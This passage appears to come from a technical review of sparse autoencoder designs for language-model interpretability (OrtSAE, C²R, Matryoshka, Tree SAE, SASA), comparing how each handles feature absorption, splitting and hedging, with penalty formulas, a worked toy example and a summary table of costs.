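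Absorption in a language model may be harder to catch this way. The "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, so a squared penalty would be about 35 times smaller than in the toy model. If the penalty applies only to each latent's closest neighbour, as in the version *C²R* describes, that neighbour may well be another word latent rather than the one for "starts with S".

Comparing every pair of 65,536 latents at each step would be slow, so the implementation in *C²R* divides the latents into random blocks of 8,192, finds the nearest neighbours within each block, and applies the penalty only every fifth step. This keeps OrtSAE's training overhead below 10%. In the five-seed test, OrtSAE's KL score was 0.9615, compared with 0.9621 for BatchTopK, a negligible loss in reconstruction.

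*C²R* adds a second element, the size of each latent's activations across a batch. Its penalty for latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$ is

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their decoder columns (or 0 if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on every input in the batch. Unlike an L1 penalty, the sum of these lengths can be higher under absorption. Take a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, with 20 containing the parent alone and five containing both features:

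| Solution | Sum of all activations (L1) | $\lVert Z_1 \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_2 \rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 30 | $5 + 2.24 = 7.24$ |
| A third absorbed | 28.6 | $4.71 + 2.36 = 7.07$ |
| Full absorption | 27.1 | $4.47 + 3.16 = 7.63$ |

The batch term penalises full absorption but slightly rewards a small amount. *C²R* proves that the term discourages further absorption only above a threshold, which is one third in this example. In the paper's trained SAEs, the threshold was around 10% for a typical pair, and 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs checked were above their own threshold. Below the threshold, the design relies on the similarity factor $\rho^2$ to discourage absorption, since this factor is 0 for a faithful pair and rises with any overlap. The design therefore has more in common with OrtSAE than its theory suggests.

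On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 60 to 120, *C²R* reports lower absorption and fewer splits than BatchTopK and OrtSAE, without a visible loss of reconstruction. Matryoshka had even lower absorption and fewer splits. *C²R* presents its design as the better compromise because Matryoshka's reconstruction is worse, but Matryoshka's loss in its own five-seed test was only about 6% of the remaining error. Someone mainly concerned with absorption would probably accept that loss.

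*C²R* and OrtSAE can also score well on the average maximum similarity between decoder columns simply because their penalties minimise almost exactly that quantity during training. A low value confirms that the penalty worked, but it doesn't show that the latents match the model's concepts better. If the model represents two distinct concepts in similar directions, pushing their latents apart could make both less accurate. *C²R* acknowledges a related risk, that its penalty may suppress legitimate overlap between features.

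A different kind of orthogonality appears in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). That design has top-level latents and more specific ones below them, and its loss includes a separate error for the top level, much like a Matryoshka SAE with two groups. A second term pushes the encoder of each latent to be orthogonal to the decoder columns of all the others. For the absorbed pair in the earlier proof, the relevant product is

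$$(u - \delta v)\cdot(v + \delta u) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

so absorption satisfies this condition at every strength. A hedged parent doesn't, because its encoder contains part of the child's direction. The second term could therefore reduce hedging when both features have latents, but any reduction in absorption between the two levels would have to come mainly from the top-level error.

### Which results are comparable

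Apart from Matryoshka, these designs have been tested mainly by the people who proposed them. The main exception is OrtSAE, which *C²R* tested while proposing a competing design. Scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together, because the language model, L0 and absorption settings all differ. For example, SASA absorbed less than Matryoshka in Dalili and Mahdavi's own test, even though SASA's 11.3% on GPT-2 small is higher than Matryoshka's 3.6% on Gemma-2-2B.

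Measures with the same name can differ between papers. Dalili and Mahdavi count full absorption when the main latents fall below an activation threshold, whereas the 2024 test required them not to activate at all. *Tree SAE* also applies its own F1 minimum when counting splits. Comparisons within a paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers, especially where the designs share their training data and L0.

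In the table below, "untested" means that none of the comparisons above measured the failure directly.

| Design | Failure reduced | Failure made worse or untested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Absorption, by about 80–90% against BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B; splitting at low L0 | More hedging expected in the inner groups; no gain in first-letter absorption on GPT-2 small at an L0 of 120 | About 6–7% more reconstruction error; about 50% more training time |
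| Matryoshka with smaller inner weights | Hedging, in toy models | More absorption than standard Matryoshka | Weights to tune, with no setting that suits every pair |
| Tree SAE | Absorption and splitting, about as much as Matryoshka | Hedging untested; partial absorption still possible | More dead latents |
| SASA | Absorption, by more than half against BatchTopK on GPT-2 small; splitting of concepts that need several dimensions | Hedging untested | About four times BatchTopK's shortfall in language-model performance; groups harder to describe |
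| OrtSAE | Absorption, but less than *C²R* or Matryoshka | Hedging untested; may separate concepts that are truly similar | Less than 10% more training time |
| *C²R* | Absorption and splitting, but less than Matryoshka | Hedging untested; may suppress legitimate overlap | Slightly more training time than OrtSAE; a penalty strength to tune |
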